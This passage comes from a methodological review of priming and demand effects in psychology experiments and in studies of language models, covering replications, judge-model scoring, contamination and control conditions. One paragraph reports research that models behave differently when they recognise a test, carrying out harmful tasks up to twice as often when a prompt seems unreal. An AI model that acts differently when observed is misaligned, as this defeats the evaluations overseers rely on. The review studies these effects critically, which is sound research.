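The recalculated average is also not clearly different from zero. If the models solved about 80% of the problems without the sentence, a relative gain of 2.58% would be an increase of about two percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. For one model on one benchmark, a difference would have to be about nine points to be significant. The largest improvement was 8.7 points, for the smaller Llama 3 on one benchmark, with a p-value of .16.

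Vaugrante and colleagues tested four other techniques in the same way, and their results show why it matters what a study measures.

| Technique | Original claim | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | 35.93% higher accuracy on average | No overall change |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Better answers in 48.5% of comparisons | 1% higher accuracy, not significant |
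| Introducing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Less accurate answers for the uneducated user | No significant difference |
| Repeating the question | 2.5% to 2.9% higher accuracy | Significant improvement in the two Llama 3 models only |

The expert result doesn't directly contradict the original finding, because the original researchers had a model judge the overall quality of the answers, and an answer can be clearer or more detailed without being more accurate. The step-by-step result may be due to a change in the models, since many newer ones reasoned step by step without being told to.

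The replication also made many comparisons of its own. On one benchmark, "Let's think step by step" lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama 3 by 11.33 points, with p below .05. This is weak evidence of harm, because the replication tested the phrase on 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and 30 independent tests of a null effect produce at least one p-value below .05 about 79% of the time. The two Llama 3 improvements from repeating the question are much stronger evidence, since both would remain significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons between a model's normal accuracy and its accuracy with one of the added texts.

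### What a "priming influence" score measures

The definition of the effect can itself be flexible. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that includes 100 tests of priming. In one test, the model reads an evocative paragraph about a volcanic eruption, then a short exchange about colour management in printing, and then has to propose three codenames for a data compression library. The control version replaces the volcano paragraph with a plain one about the Dewey Decimal library system and keeps the rest the same.

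The judge, a second model called GPT-4o-mini, compares the two sets of codenames and gives a "priming influence score" from 0 to 100. The 17 models that Qin and colleagues tested had average scores between 42.67 and 51.95. The scoring procedure doesn't support the conclusion that priming is about half as strong as it could be.

The judge isn't blind. Its instructions name the theme, list the images and emotions associated with it, include both paragraphs, and state which codenames came after the priming paragraph. The judge then has to look for elements of the theme in those codenames. "Ember" would be a plausible name for a software library without any mention of a volcano, but a judge looking for volcanoes may count it as evidence of priming.

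Qin and colleagues did try to prevent inflated scores. They told the judge to assume zero influence unless there is strong evidence, and to ignore anything that also appears in the control output. The score can't exceed 20 without a clear verbal echo of the paragraph, or 40 if the codenames match the theme in only one respect, such as its setting or its mood. The judge also rounds down to the nearest 5.

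These precautions are sensible, but the number depends partly on them, and a different limit would have produced different averages. The instructions call the judge "PrimingJudge v5", which suggests that there were earlier versions, but the paper reports results for only one. Researchers normally revise instructions while developing a measure, but it is a problem if they choose a version because they like its scores.

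The paper's main omission is a score for pairs in which neither output followed the priming paragraph. Without it, nobody knows what score corresponds to zero effect. The models wrote their codenames at a temperature of 0.8, so two answers to the same control prompt would usually differ. Qin and colleagues could have labelled one of them "experimental" and asked the judge to score it. If such pairs averaged 5, the models' overall average of about 47 would be strong evidence of priming, but if they averaged 40, most of the score would come from the judge.

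Other results suggest that the score does respond to the theme, though not consistently. In a separate test, the researchers saved the main content of the priming paragraph in a memory system for the model to use. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 49.90 to 75.35, as expected if the score measures use of the theme, but the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 44.12 to 30.00.

The human comparison is harder to understand. Qin and colleagues report that all five doctoral students who took the whole benchmark scored 100% in every part, including priming, and that the scorers used the same rubric as for the models. But the rubric's highest band ends at 95, so the students' 100% can't be an average of scores from those bands. It is also unclear why a higher score should be better. A person whose codenames were all about volcanoes would have followed the theme very closely, but the names might not suit a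 compression library. In the models, higher priming scores correlated with more violations of the task's instructions (r = .63).

Qin and colleagues checked the benchmark with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the top 11 places in the overall ranking didn't change. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on one judge, but it is weak support for the priming score, because the ranking also includes two other kinds of test, on which the models differed much more. The two judges could also share a bias if both were told which output was supposed to show priming.

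### A ranking that did not survive its own audit

Flexibility can also remain after every output has been collected and scored. Sarkar examined this in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (September 2026) by auditing a ranking from the same project. In the task, which did not involve priming, eight models read prompts and listed the rules and conditions in them. Sarkar ranked the models by how closely each model's lists agreed when the same request was repeated.

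Sarkar tested whether the consistency ranking depended on the choice of prompts by resampling the prompts 10,000 times and ranking the models again each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the usable samples, and the second-worst kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%, so the results were enough to identify the least consistent model but not the most consistent one. The first-place model had results for only three prompts, while the second-place model had results for 22.

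The ranking also depended on an unrecorded decision about which results to keep. Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds, so some combinations of model and prompt had more than one set of results. Two reasonable rules are to keep the results from the round with the largest budget or to keep the earliest results. Switching between these rules changed the figures for four of the eight models and the ranks of three of them. The share of combinations in which a model gave the same list every time fell from about 28% to 20.5%, although none of the outputs had changed.

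An ambiguous setting had an even larger effect. Sarkar asked how often the average number of items in a model's lists settled before the last run. The documentation defined "settled" as staying within 5% of the final average, while the program used a fixed margin of 0.05 items. Of 98 combinations, 80 settled by the first definition and 50 by the second.

An earlier version of the study also described two families of models as inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the program treated any reply that took more than 60 seconds as a failed connection, which would tend to exclude models that generate long reasoning before they answer. Sarkar withdrew the claim because the cause of the failures remains uncertain.

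Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the one about the worst model remained strongly supported. This is a single case, and Sarkar doesn't estimate how common such problems are. But there was no sign of a search for a favourable result, which fits Gelman and Loken's argument that flexible analysis can mislead without intent. Sarkar could test the alternatives because the project had saved 293 raw outputs. The study could no longer be rerun because the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models within ten weeks.

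## Demand effects and models that know the experiment

### Subjects who want to help

A demand effect changes a study's results, unlike selective reporting, which changes which results readers see. It occurs when subjects' responses come from their own idea of what the experimenter expects and not from the process under study. Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that this happens because most volunteers want the experiment to succeed.

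Orne's evidence was informal, with only three or four people in each group. Acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour asked "Why?" when told it was five push-ups, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, subjects received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Subjects kept going for hours even when a card told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They explained afterwards that they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

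Someone this cooperative will try to work out the hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it. Orne called the cues that reveal the hypothesis "demand characteristics". They include rumours about the study, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For instance, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. Orne thought people mostly respond to such cues without realising it, and suspected that the strongest cues hint at the purpose without making it obvious. If the purpose is too obvious, some people bias their responses against the hypothesis in an effort to be honest.

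Asking subjects afterwards what they guessed about the study's purpose only partly solves the problem. Subjects know that admitting to a correct guess may disqualify them, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose their data, so neither has much reason to press the question.

Experimenter expectancy is a separate problem, in which the experimenter's own beliefs affect the result. An experimenter who expects slowness may speak more slowly, and a subject may copy this without guessing the hypothesis. The experimenter may also make biased measurements. Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, explain why both problems are worse than ordinary disturbances. An experimenter's clothes affect every group alike, so they only add noise. Expectations can affect one group more than another and create a false difference, which a larger sample makes easier to detect. Klein and colleagues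 checked 346 experiments from two leading journals and found that most of the laboratory studies did not report whether an experimenter was in the room.

### The walking study with hidden sensors

The walking study was open to both problems, since a person with a stopwatch timed the students and the published report gives little detail about the experimenter who handed out the word task. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated it in Brussels with 120 students. Four experimenters, who knew nothing about the original study, gave each student a sealed envelope with old-age or neutral words. Two hidden infrared sensors then timed the student over 9.75 metres of corridor.

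The primed students were very slightly faster, averaging 6.27 seconds against 6.39 for the others (*d* of about −0.07, with a margin of error of roughly 0.36). This rules out effects as large as the original 1.04 and 0.79, but not a small slowing.

For a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues recruited 50 new students and 10 new experimenters. In a one-hour briefing, they told half of the experimenters that primed students would walk more slowly, and the other half that they would walk faster. Each experimenter's first participant was an accomplice who behaved as predicted. The experimenters could easily see which students had received the old-age words. They also timed the walk with a stopwatch, because the researchers had told them the sensors were unreliable.

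| Experimenters expected primed students to be | Timing | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Sensor measurements showed that primed students walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters' stopwatch times also showed primed students walking faster when the experimenter expected that, but this was a measurement error. The experimenters' expectations had therefore changed both how some students walked and how the experimenters timed them.

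Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the expectations work together, since expecting speed did not make anyone walk faster. However, the experimenters always knew which words each participant had received, so the design can't show that the words contributed anything. Testing this requires misleading some experimenters about who received which prime. *The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming* reports four such experiments, run after a double-blind experiment found no effect. In these four, participants' behaviour changed with the prime the experimenters believed they had received, not the actual one.

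The size of the slowing in Brussels is also uncertain. The analysis treats the 50 students as independent, although only ten experimenters tested them, five expecting slowness and five expecting speed. Doyen and colleagues found no significant similarity between students who had the same experimenter, but ten experimenters are too few for that check to be very reassuring. Walking times also varied much less in the second experiment than in the first, for no obvious reason. The gap of 0.43 seconds gives a *d* of about 1.3 with the second experiment's standard deviations, but only about 0.25 with those from the first.

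### Bargh's reply

Bargh replied in a March 2012 blog post that there was "no possible way" the original experimenter could have passed on any expectations, because that person did not know the hypothesis or which words a student had received. Yong (2012), in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor*, reports another psychologist's objection. Matt Craddock pointed out that the experimenter had packed the envelopes beforehand, and so had plenty of time to study the words. Yong found too little detail in the 1996 paper to settle the matter.

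If Bargh is right, experimenter expectancy did not produce the original effect, so the second Brussels experiment doesn't explain it. But as Schimmack points out on Replication Index, Bargh's reply doesn't address the first experiment, which found no slowing with a larger sample and objective timing. The reply even makes the conflict harder to explain, because both teams would then have used experimenters who did not know the condition, yet only one team found an effect. Bargh's other objections were about differences in procedure.

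Keeping experimenters ignorant also can't stop subjects from forming their own ideas. In the original study, only 1 of 19 people questioned showed awareness of the words' influence. In the first Brussels experiment, 4 of the 60 primed students said without being asked that the sentences had to do with old people. But when asked to choose among four pictures, the primed group picked the elderly person more often than chance, so they had noticed more than they reported. Still, 96% of the students saw no connection between the sentences and their walking, so few can have slowed down on purpose to please anyone.

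### How large demand effects are

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied openly stated demand cues. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by *g* = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples.

That is too small to produce the original walking effect, but it is more than half the average effect of 0.37 in Dai and colleagues' collection of priming studies. Demand effects also vary widely. The prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.46 to 0.89, and if the true effects are normally distributed, about a quarter of them go against the hypothesis. Demand cues can therefore create a false effect or hide a real one, much as Orne expected.

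Knowing the hypothesis does not always change behaviour, either. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports on 2,254 people who shared money in a game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitude to a group. Giving some of them information about the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. All of this evidence concerns explicit cues, so it can't show how strong the subtler cues in a priming laboratory were.

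### Three routes to the expected answer

In a study of a language model, a program can send every prompt, which removes the experimenter's manner as a source of bias, but somebody still writes the prompts and decides how to score the replies. Biased scoring is a close equivalent of biased timing. In Qin and colleagues' test of codenames, the judge model was not blinded to which output had followed the priming paragraph, just as the experimenters with stopwatches knew who had read the old-age words.

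A model can behave like Orne's good subject without wishing to help science. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and to give answers that people approve of, so a chatbot may well give the answer that a prompt suggests. A model can arrive at the result a researcher expects in at least three ways.

| Route | What changes the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The prompt suggests which answer the researcher wants | The kettle question begins "This is a study of how kindness increases leniency" |
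| Recognition | The prompt resembles a published experiment | The prompt contains scrambled sentences with "bingo", "wrinkle" and "Florida" |
| Evaluation awareness | The prompt looks like a test and not like real use | A stray sentence about a calendar comes before a refund question that ends "Answer Yes or No" |

A hint can influence a model that has no knowledge of psychology, and it can be strong enough to hide the effect being tested. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a September 2026 study by Joy Bose, tested whether a model is more willing to grant a burdensome request after a favour. When the prompt described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it agreed every time, with or without the favour. It almost never agreed when described as sceptical and comfortable with disagreement, so under both descriptions the favour had little or no room to make a difference.

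A model can recognise an experiment only if the experiment or its reported result was in the training data, which is called contamination. Contamination is a serious rival explanation because the model can learn from the published result which way the answer should move. The problem is familiar from tests of knowledge. In work that Bose cites, accuracy fell by an average of 57% when researchers rewrote multiple-choice answers so that memorised wording no longer helped.

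Evaluation awareness can shift a model's behaviour in either direction. According to research summarised by Bose, models that reason before answering can detect a test. They refuse more when the prompt seems to be an audit and comply more when the request seems hypothetical. They carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompt as unreal.

Klein and colleagues' distinction between noise and bias is useful here. The kind-man and tall-man versions of the kettle prompt look equally artificial, so awareness of being tested should affect both. That awareness may change how often the model answers "Yes" without creating a gap between the two versions. Bias is a greater risk if the prime makes one version look more like a test, or if the model also generates a guess about the test's purpose.

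### Naming a famous experiment

Bose's design separates some of these possibilities. Each experiment had a named version, in which the prompt stated which classic study the model was taking part in, and an unnamed version, which presented the same task as routine. Bose ran each version with both the textbook task and invented material that had the same structure but wording unlikely to match anything in the training data.

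One of the tasks was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In the original, a person says which of three lines matches another line after several actors all give the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted participants wrote a wrong answer in a shared transcript before the model replied. The invented version used strings of symbols in place of lines. The table shows how often each model went along with the group, in 120 trials per cell.

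| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Naming the study raised the conformity rate of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from zero to more than twice the human rate. In its conforming answers, the model stated the correct line and then gave the group's answer. The rates for the two Llama models stayed near zero whether or not the study was named.

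The unnamed line task kept the lines and the unanimous group from Asch's study, one of the most famous in psychology, but the models showed no conformity. If a familiar set-up were enough to make these models act out the textbook result, some conformity should have appeared. The models may still have recognised the study, but any recognition had no visible effect on their answers.

It is less clear why the name had such a large effect. The prompt called the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and the word "conformity" may work as an instruction to conform. Bose acknowledges this and proposes mislabelling the line task, for example as a study of anchoring, but has not yet run that test. Another useful test would credit a conformity experiment to an invented psychologist. If the rate stayed near 83%, the effect would not depend on the model's memory of Asch.

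One of the Llama models shows signs of having memorised the experiment. When the prompt both named the study and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% of trials with symbols. This suggests that the effect depended on the familiar task. The evidence is imperfect because the symbols were harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10% on them even without a group. Under the same conditions, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7% with lines to 85.8% with symbols.

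Bose ran the other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. In the framing experiment, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. They choose the certain outcome more often when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains rather than losses, by about 50 percentage points. Without the name, the model nearly always took the certain option, so its difference was about 2 points. With the name, the difference was 62 points for the textbook story and 79 for an invented one. If the model were repeating a memorised figure, the textbook story should have produced the larger effect. The model could still have learned that framing experiments generally show a gap between gains and losses, and changing the story would not remove that knowledge.

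Anchoring followed a different pattern. People who see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate close to it. On Bose's scale, 0 means that the number had no influence and 1 means that the estimate moved all the way to it. People score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Naming the study made little difference. The high scores may not reflect a bias, because nobody can know the price of an invented commodity and it is reasonable to use the number in the prompt when no other information is available.

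The sunk-cost experiment tested whether the model would continue a failing project because of money already spent. People are about 35 points more likely to continue after an earlier investment. For the model, the difference never exceeded 2 points, even when the prompt named the effect. Naming a well-known bias therefore does not always make this model display it. The stories stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have made the answer too obvious, but the correct line was obvious as well.

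A label can also affect whether the model answers at all. In an experiment on favouritism between groups, the model had to divide points between members of two groups. Naming the study raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups were based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and lowered them from 19.4% to 10% when the groups were based on a coin flip. If researchers drop the refusals, the answers they compare with and without the study's name have been filtered differently. Bose nearly missed this result because the model wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones, so the program counted the refusals as unreadable replies.

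None of these are priming tasks, because the group's answers, the anchor and the description of the outcomes are part of the problem the model has to solve, whereas a prime should be irrelevant to it. The experiments matter here because they show that a few words about the purpose of a study can produce a large effect where the rate was zero.

### Results that fail in people

Failed replications allow another test of whether a model is drawing on reports of the experiments. If a model reproduces an effect that is real in people, it could have learned the pattern from those reports or from ordinary writing, in which people show the effect without mentioning it. If the effect is not real, ordinary writing doesn't contain the pattern, so a model that still reproduces it is probably reflecting the literature that reported it.

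This inference is only probable, especially for behavioural priming. Texts about old people often mention slowness, so a model that has just processed "bingo" and "wrinkle" might describe a character as walking slowly even if it learned nothing from the 1996 paper. The prompt may also hint at the expected result. A model that does not reproduce a failed effect may still have been trained on descriptions of the experiment, because its training data may include the failed replications too.

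Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, provide data for such a test, although they aimed to predict which findings would replicate. They took 14 effects from Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018. Nine had replicated in people and five had not. Four models (GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Mistral) answered the original questions about 1,000 times per effect, at up to four temperatures.

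All 14 original studies had reported positive results, so a model that only repeated the original literature should reproduce the effects that held up and those that failed about equally often. Instead, the published accuracy scores imply that, across all models and temperatures, the models reproduced about 41% of the effects that had held up and 16% of those that had failed. These percentages are only a rough guide because they combine repeated tests of the same 14 effects. They also don't show whether the models reflect people's behaviour or the replication project's results, which came out before any of these models existed.

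One of the five failed effects resembles behavioural priming. In the original study, people who read a passage describing a natural event as structured were more willing to pursue their goals than people who read a version describing it as random. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, earlier gave the same 14 studies to GPT-3.5, so the studies have now been run on five models. The ranges cover temperatures from 0.1 to 1.

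| Who responded | Effect of the structured passage (*d*) |
|---|---|
| People, original study | 0.49 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.13 to 0.04 |

Every model's result is much closer to the replication's than to the original study's, so there is no sign here that the models are imitating the published effect. Three of the individual results are significant, two in the original direction and one in the opposite direction. These three are weak evidence about structure because each comes from many runs of a single pair of passages.

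The main exception is GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, which reproduced three of the five effects that had failed to replicate but only two of those that had replicated. One of the three was the effect of the structured passage, with a *d* of just 0.10. Another of the three, on whether people see a film director's encouragement of gay kissing as intentional, appeared in some models and reversed in others.

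The third is a better candidate for a result the model is repeating from the literature. In the original study, people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50, and more of them chose the kiss when each prize had only a 1% chance than when both were certain. Many Labs 2 found a slight difference in the opposite direction. GPT-4o showed the original effect at all three temperatures that Saynova and colleagues tried, with a *d* between 0.16 and 0.40. Recall of the original study would explain this, but so would a tendency to treat money as the sensible choice when it is guaranteed. Bose's method of replacing the familiar content could help separate these explanations, for instance by offering a different treat instead of the kiss.

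Park and colleagues found one more candidate when GPT-3.5 reproduced an effect in which a parent with both very good and very bad qualities is more likely to be awarded custody of a child and also more likely to be denied it. Many Labs 2 found the opposite in people, and none of the four models that Saynova and colleagues tested reproduced the original effect. Park and colleagues got no usable result from six of their 14 studies, because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time.

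This uniformity is a reason to compare only the direction of the effects, because even a small difference gives a very large *d* when the answers hardly vary. Saynova and colleagues obtained values as high as 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. But even the direction can be unstable. In three cases, changing the temperature reversed a significant effect, and the reversed effect was also significant.

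### Primes that fade in a simulated game

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, argue, by contrast, that primed models can do more than repeat published results. They had copies of GPT-4o mini play a public goods game. Each of four players started with $20 and decided how much to put into a shared pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed, even though each player could earn more by keeping their own money.

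In a human experiment with 100 people, players contributed about 60% of their money when the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when it was called the "Taxation Game". The models showed a larger gap in the same direction. Sreedhar and colleagues recognised that this could come from recall of the human experiment, so they designed two tests that, as far as they knew, nobody had run on people.

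In one test, some players read "we are family", "mine is also yours" and "caring for each other" before the game, while others read phrases such as "I want to profit". The phrases came from research on a different game. The first group contributed about 65% and the second about 30%. In the other test, the players played five rounds under the two names, because earlier research on a competitive game had found that priming fades with time.

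| Name of the game | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork Game | 75% | 55% |
| Taxation Game | 30% | 45% |

The gap shrank from 45 points to 10. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that the models are "not just parroting past literature", since they transferred a finding from one game to another.

The argument is some evidence against word-for-word recall, because no result had been published for this exact combination, but it doesn't rule out more general knowledge of the literature. In an earlier study cited in the paper, words about cooperation raised people's contributions to a public goods game, so the effect of the "family" phrases was not new to this kind of game. A model could also have learned that cooperative words increase cooperation and that priming wears off, just as gpt-oss-120B may have learned what framing experiments usually show.

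The fading also has a simpler explanation. Each game had two "Teamwork" players and two "Taxation" players, and all four learned the outcome after every round. With the average contributions in the table, a Teamwork player finished the first round with $21.80 and a Taxation player with $30.80, which gave Teamwork players an ordinary reason to contribute less. If the Taxation players also moved towards the others' contributions, the two groups would converge even if the names kept their full influence.

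Sreedhar and colleagues argue that the rise in contributions among Taxation players suggests a fading prime, because people normally contribute less over time. But players who adjust to one another would produce the same rise. The experiment had no games in which all four players saw the same name and no games without a prime, so the results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The name also stayed in each player's private description throughout, so it did not become more distant the way a word read minutes earlier does for a person.

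Sreedhar and colleagues note that people's contributions in this game typically fall from about half to almost nothing over repeated rounds. The average across the four simulated players barely moved, from 52.5% to 50%. The simulation thus reproduced the fading that its designers had predicted, but not the decline seen in people.

Other work that Sreedhar and colleagues cite gives better evidence that models don't depend on published results. When a model predicted the results of 70 social science experiments, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the published results and at 0.90 with unpublished ones that could not have been in its training data, so recall of individual papers can't explain the second figure. But a psychologist who knows the field can predict an effect without being susceptible to it, and a model that has learned what experimenters usually find could likewise produce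 the expected answer to a new prime from that knowledge alone.

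## Control conditions and rival explanations

One rival explanation for a priming result in a language model is that the model has knowledge of earlier experiments. Another is that almost any added text can change the answer, whatever the text means. A neutral control that matches the prime in everything but meaning can rule out the second explanation.

### Why an empty prompt is a poor comparison

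In the kettle example, the probability of "Yes" is .56 after the kind man and .50 after the tall one. Suppose the researcher also asks about the refund with no calendar sentence and gets .40. The total shift then has two parts:

prime − empty = (neutral − empty) + (prime − neutral)

.16 = .10 + .06

A researcher who compares the prompt with the kind man only to the empty prompt will report a shift of 16 points, but the prompt with the tall man also produces a shift of 10 points. Any sentence about the calendar makes the prompt longer and more like a story, and adds a man who has nothing to do with the shop, so only the remaining 6 points can come from the word "kind".

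Comparing a prime with an empty prompt can get the direction of its effect wrong. If the refund rate were .62 with the question alone and lower with "kind", a researcher would conclude that kindness makes the model stricter, even though "kind" still leads to more refunds than "tall".

The right control depends on the claim, because each comparison leaves different explanations open.

| The kind man compared with | What could explain a difference |
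|---|---|
| No calendar sentence | Any extra sentence, the calendar, the man, or kindness |
| "The calendar on the wall shows a gate." | The mention of a person, or kindness |
| "... shows a tall man beside a gate." | Kindness, or any pleasant word |
| "... shows a cheerful man beside a gate." | Kindness, or some other difference between the two words |

Ong's results for Pixtral, where adding any picture mattered more than its content, show that the problem is not hypothetical.

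### Moral distractors

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether an unpleasant story makes models choose less moral actions. They took 30 short stories from a database of texts rated for pleasantness (ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative) and rewrote them in the second person. In the printed examples, "you" enjoy breakfast with a newspaper, brush out a stiff hairdo, or wait at a train station while a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve. After the story, the prompt continued with "Later," and a moral choice.

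In 687 of the choices, one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly and averaged them over both orders of the two options. The table shows the average probability of the right action.

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
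| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The abstract reports shifts of over 30%. That figure comes from Llama 3.2, a small model, and compares negative stories with no story at all. In the table, the negative stories lowered the score by 29.7 points, but neutral stories lowered it by 20.5, a difference of only 9.2 points. Even the pleasant stories lowered it by 21.5, although Shaw and colleagues had predicted they would raise it.

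For Qwen, the effect is slightly larger with the neutral control, at 12.7 points instead of 11.9. No other model in this test shows as large a difference between negative and neutral stories. GPT-4.1's score fell by only 0.9 points, but its probability of choosing the wrong action rose from 0.36% to 1.25%, which could reasonably matter to someone worried about rare failures.

A model may score lower because it has lost track of the question, even if its morals are no worse. A model that always picked the first option would score 50%, since each choice appears in both orders. Suppose Llama picked by position in 44% of cases after a neutral story and 64% after a negative one, and otherwise answered as it does with no story. That would reproduce both of its averages without any change in its moral preferences. Shaw and colleagues could test this by putting the same stories before easy questions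 unrelated to morality.

Another experiment by Shaw and colleagues is better evidence that the negative stories have a directional effect. They had the models judge 500 everyday actions as good, acceptable or wrong, and predicted more disapproval after negative stories. The table shows the average probability of "It's wrong".

| Model | No story | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
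| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.3% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.9% | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.0% | 35.5% | 32.8% |

If negative stories had confused the models into guessing, the probability of each of the three options would have moved towards a third. Gemma's probability of "wrong" rose well above a third. Qwen's rose to about a third, but its probability of "good" fell slightly, from 9.1% after neutral stories to 8.0% after negative ones, whereas guessing would have raised it. So confusion can't explain these two results.

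The conclusion for GPT-4.1 depends on which control is used. The model was 3.8 points more likely to call an action wrong after a negative story than with no story, as predicted, but 2.7 points less likely than after a neutral story. Both differences are significant in the published analysis. The stories averaged 941 characters and the questions 57, so an effect from adding any story is unsurprising.

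A third experiment used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Shaw and colleagues report that positive stories increased support for the poster, compared with no story. Qwen's probability of judging the poster not at fault rose by 28 points after positive stories, but it also rose by 26 points after neutral stories and 32 after negative ones. The pleasantness of the positive stories therefore explains very little of the increase.

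The p-values make many of these differences look more certain than they are. The statistical model treats the scenarios as a random sample but not the stories, although each category has only ten stories. This is pseudoreplication again. If the effects of stories in the same category have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two categories has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Qwen's differences of 12.7 and 16.2 points would still be clearly significant. GPT-4.1's reversal of 2.7 points would have a *z* of only about 1.2, although its published p-value is 4 × 10⁻⁹.

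It is also doubtful whether the stories are irrelevant to the choice. The word "Later" was meant to separate the story from the choice, but it also implies that both involve the same person. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen reason before answering, one of its reasoning texts included the possibility that an earlier experience with a messy roommate had put the user in a bad mood. It is sensible to consider this when predicting what a character will do. Reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Another useful control would present the story as a stranger's diary entry that happened to be on the same page.

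The printed examples also differ in more than pleasantness. The negative one shows another person behaving badly, while the neutral one has nobody else in it. A story about stubbing a toe would be unpleasant without giving the model an example of bad conduct.

Shaw and colleagues write that their results mirror trends in human psychology. They cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. These experiments resemble the behavioural priming studies that failed to replicate. The paper cites no close replications of them, though it mentions that critics dispute the validity of such experiments. The lawnmower result also has a mundane rival explanation, since noise makes it harder to hear someone and gives people a reason to leave. The human studies therefore lend little support to a similar result in a model.

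### Five numbers and a dinner party

Researchers had already found that training a model on insecure code, or on numbers with extremist associations, could lead to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, tested whether such numbers have an effect when they appear only in the prompt. In each prompt, Abram gave the model five example questions about thinking of a number, with their answers, and then asked it to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party.

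One of the ten conditions had no examples, and the other nine each had a single set of five answers. The sets included arbitrary numbers such as 284, nonsense words such as "blarn", lucky numbers such as 777, references to science fiction such as 1984, and neo-Nazi codes such as 88. Abram ran each condition 100 times on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, shuffling the order of the five answers. A program extracted the guests' names and counted those on a list of "dark" figures.

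Haiku's guest lists hardly changed. Sonnet's became darker in every condition with examples, including the one with lucky numbers. After the neo-Nazi codes, a few of its lists named only Nazi leaders. After the nonsense words, about 40% of its responses contained more nonsense and no dinner party. Opus showed a smaller shift towards dark figures and never produced a Nazi guest list.

Abram concludes that the format and the meaning of the examples both affect the output. The evidence for an effect of format is good, because the nonsense words have no meaning and the lucky numbers have the wrong one. The main results measure changes from the prompt without examples, so they combine the two effects. Measuring changes from the arbitrary numbers, which the experiment included, would have given clearer evidence for an effect of meaning.

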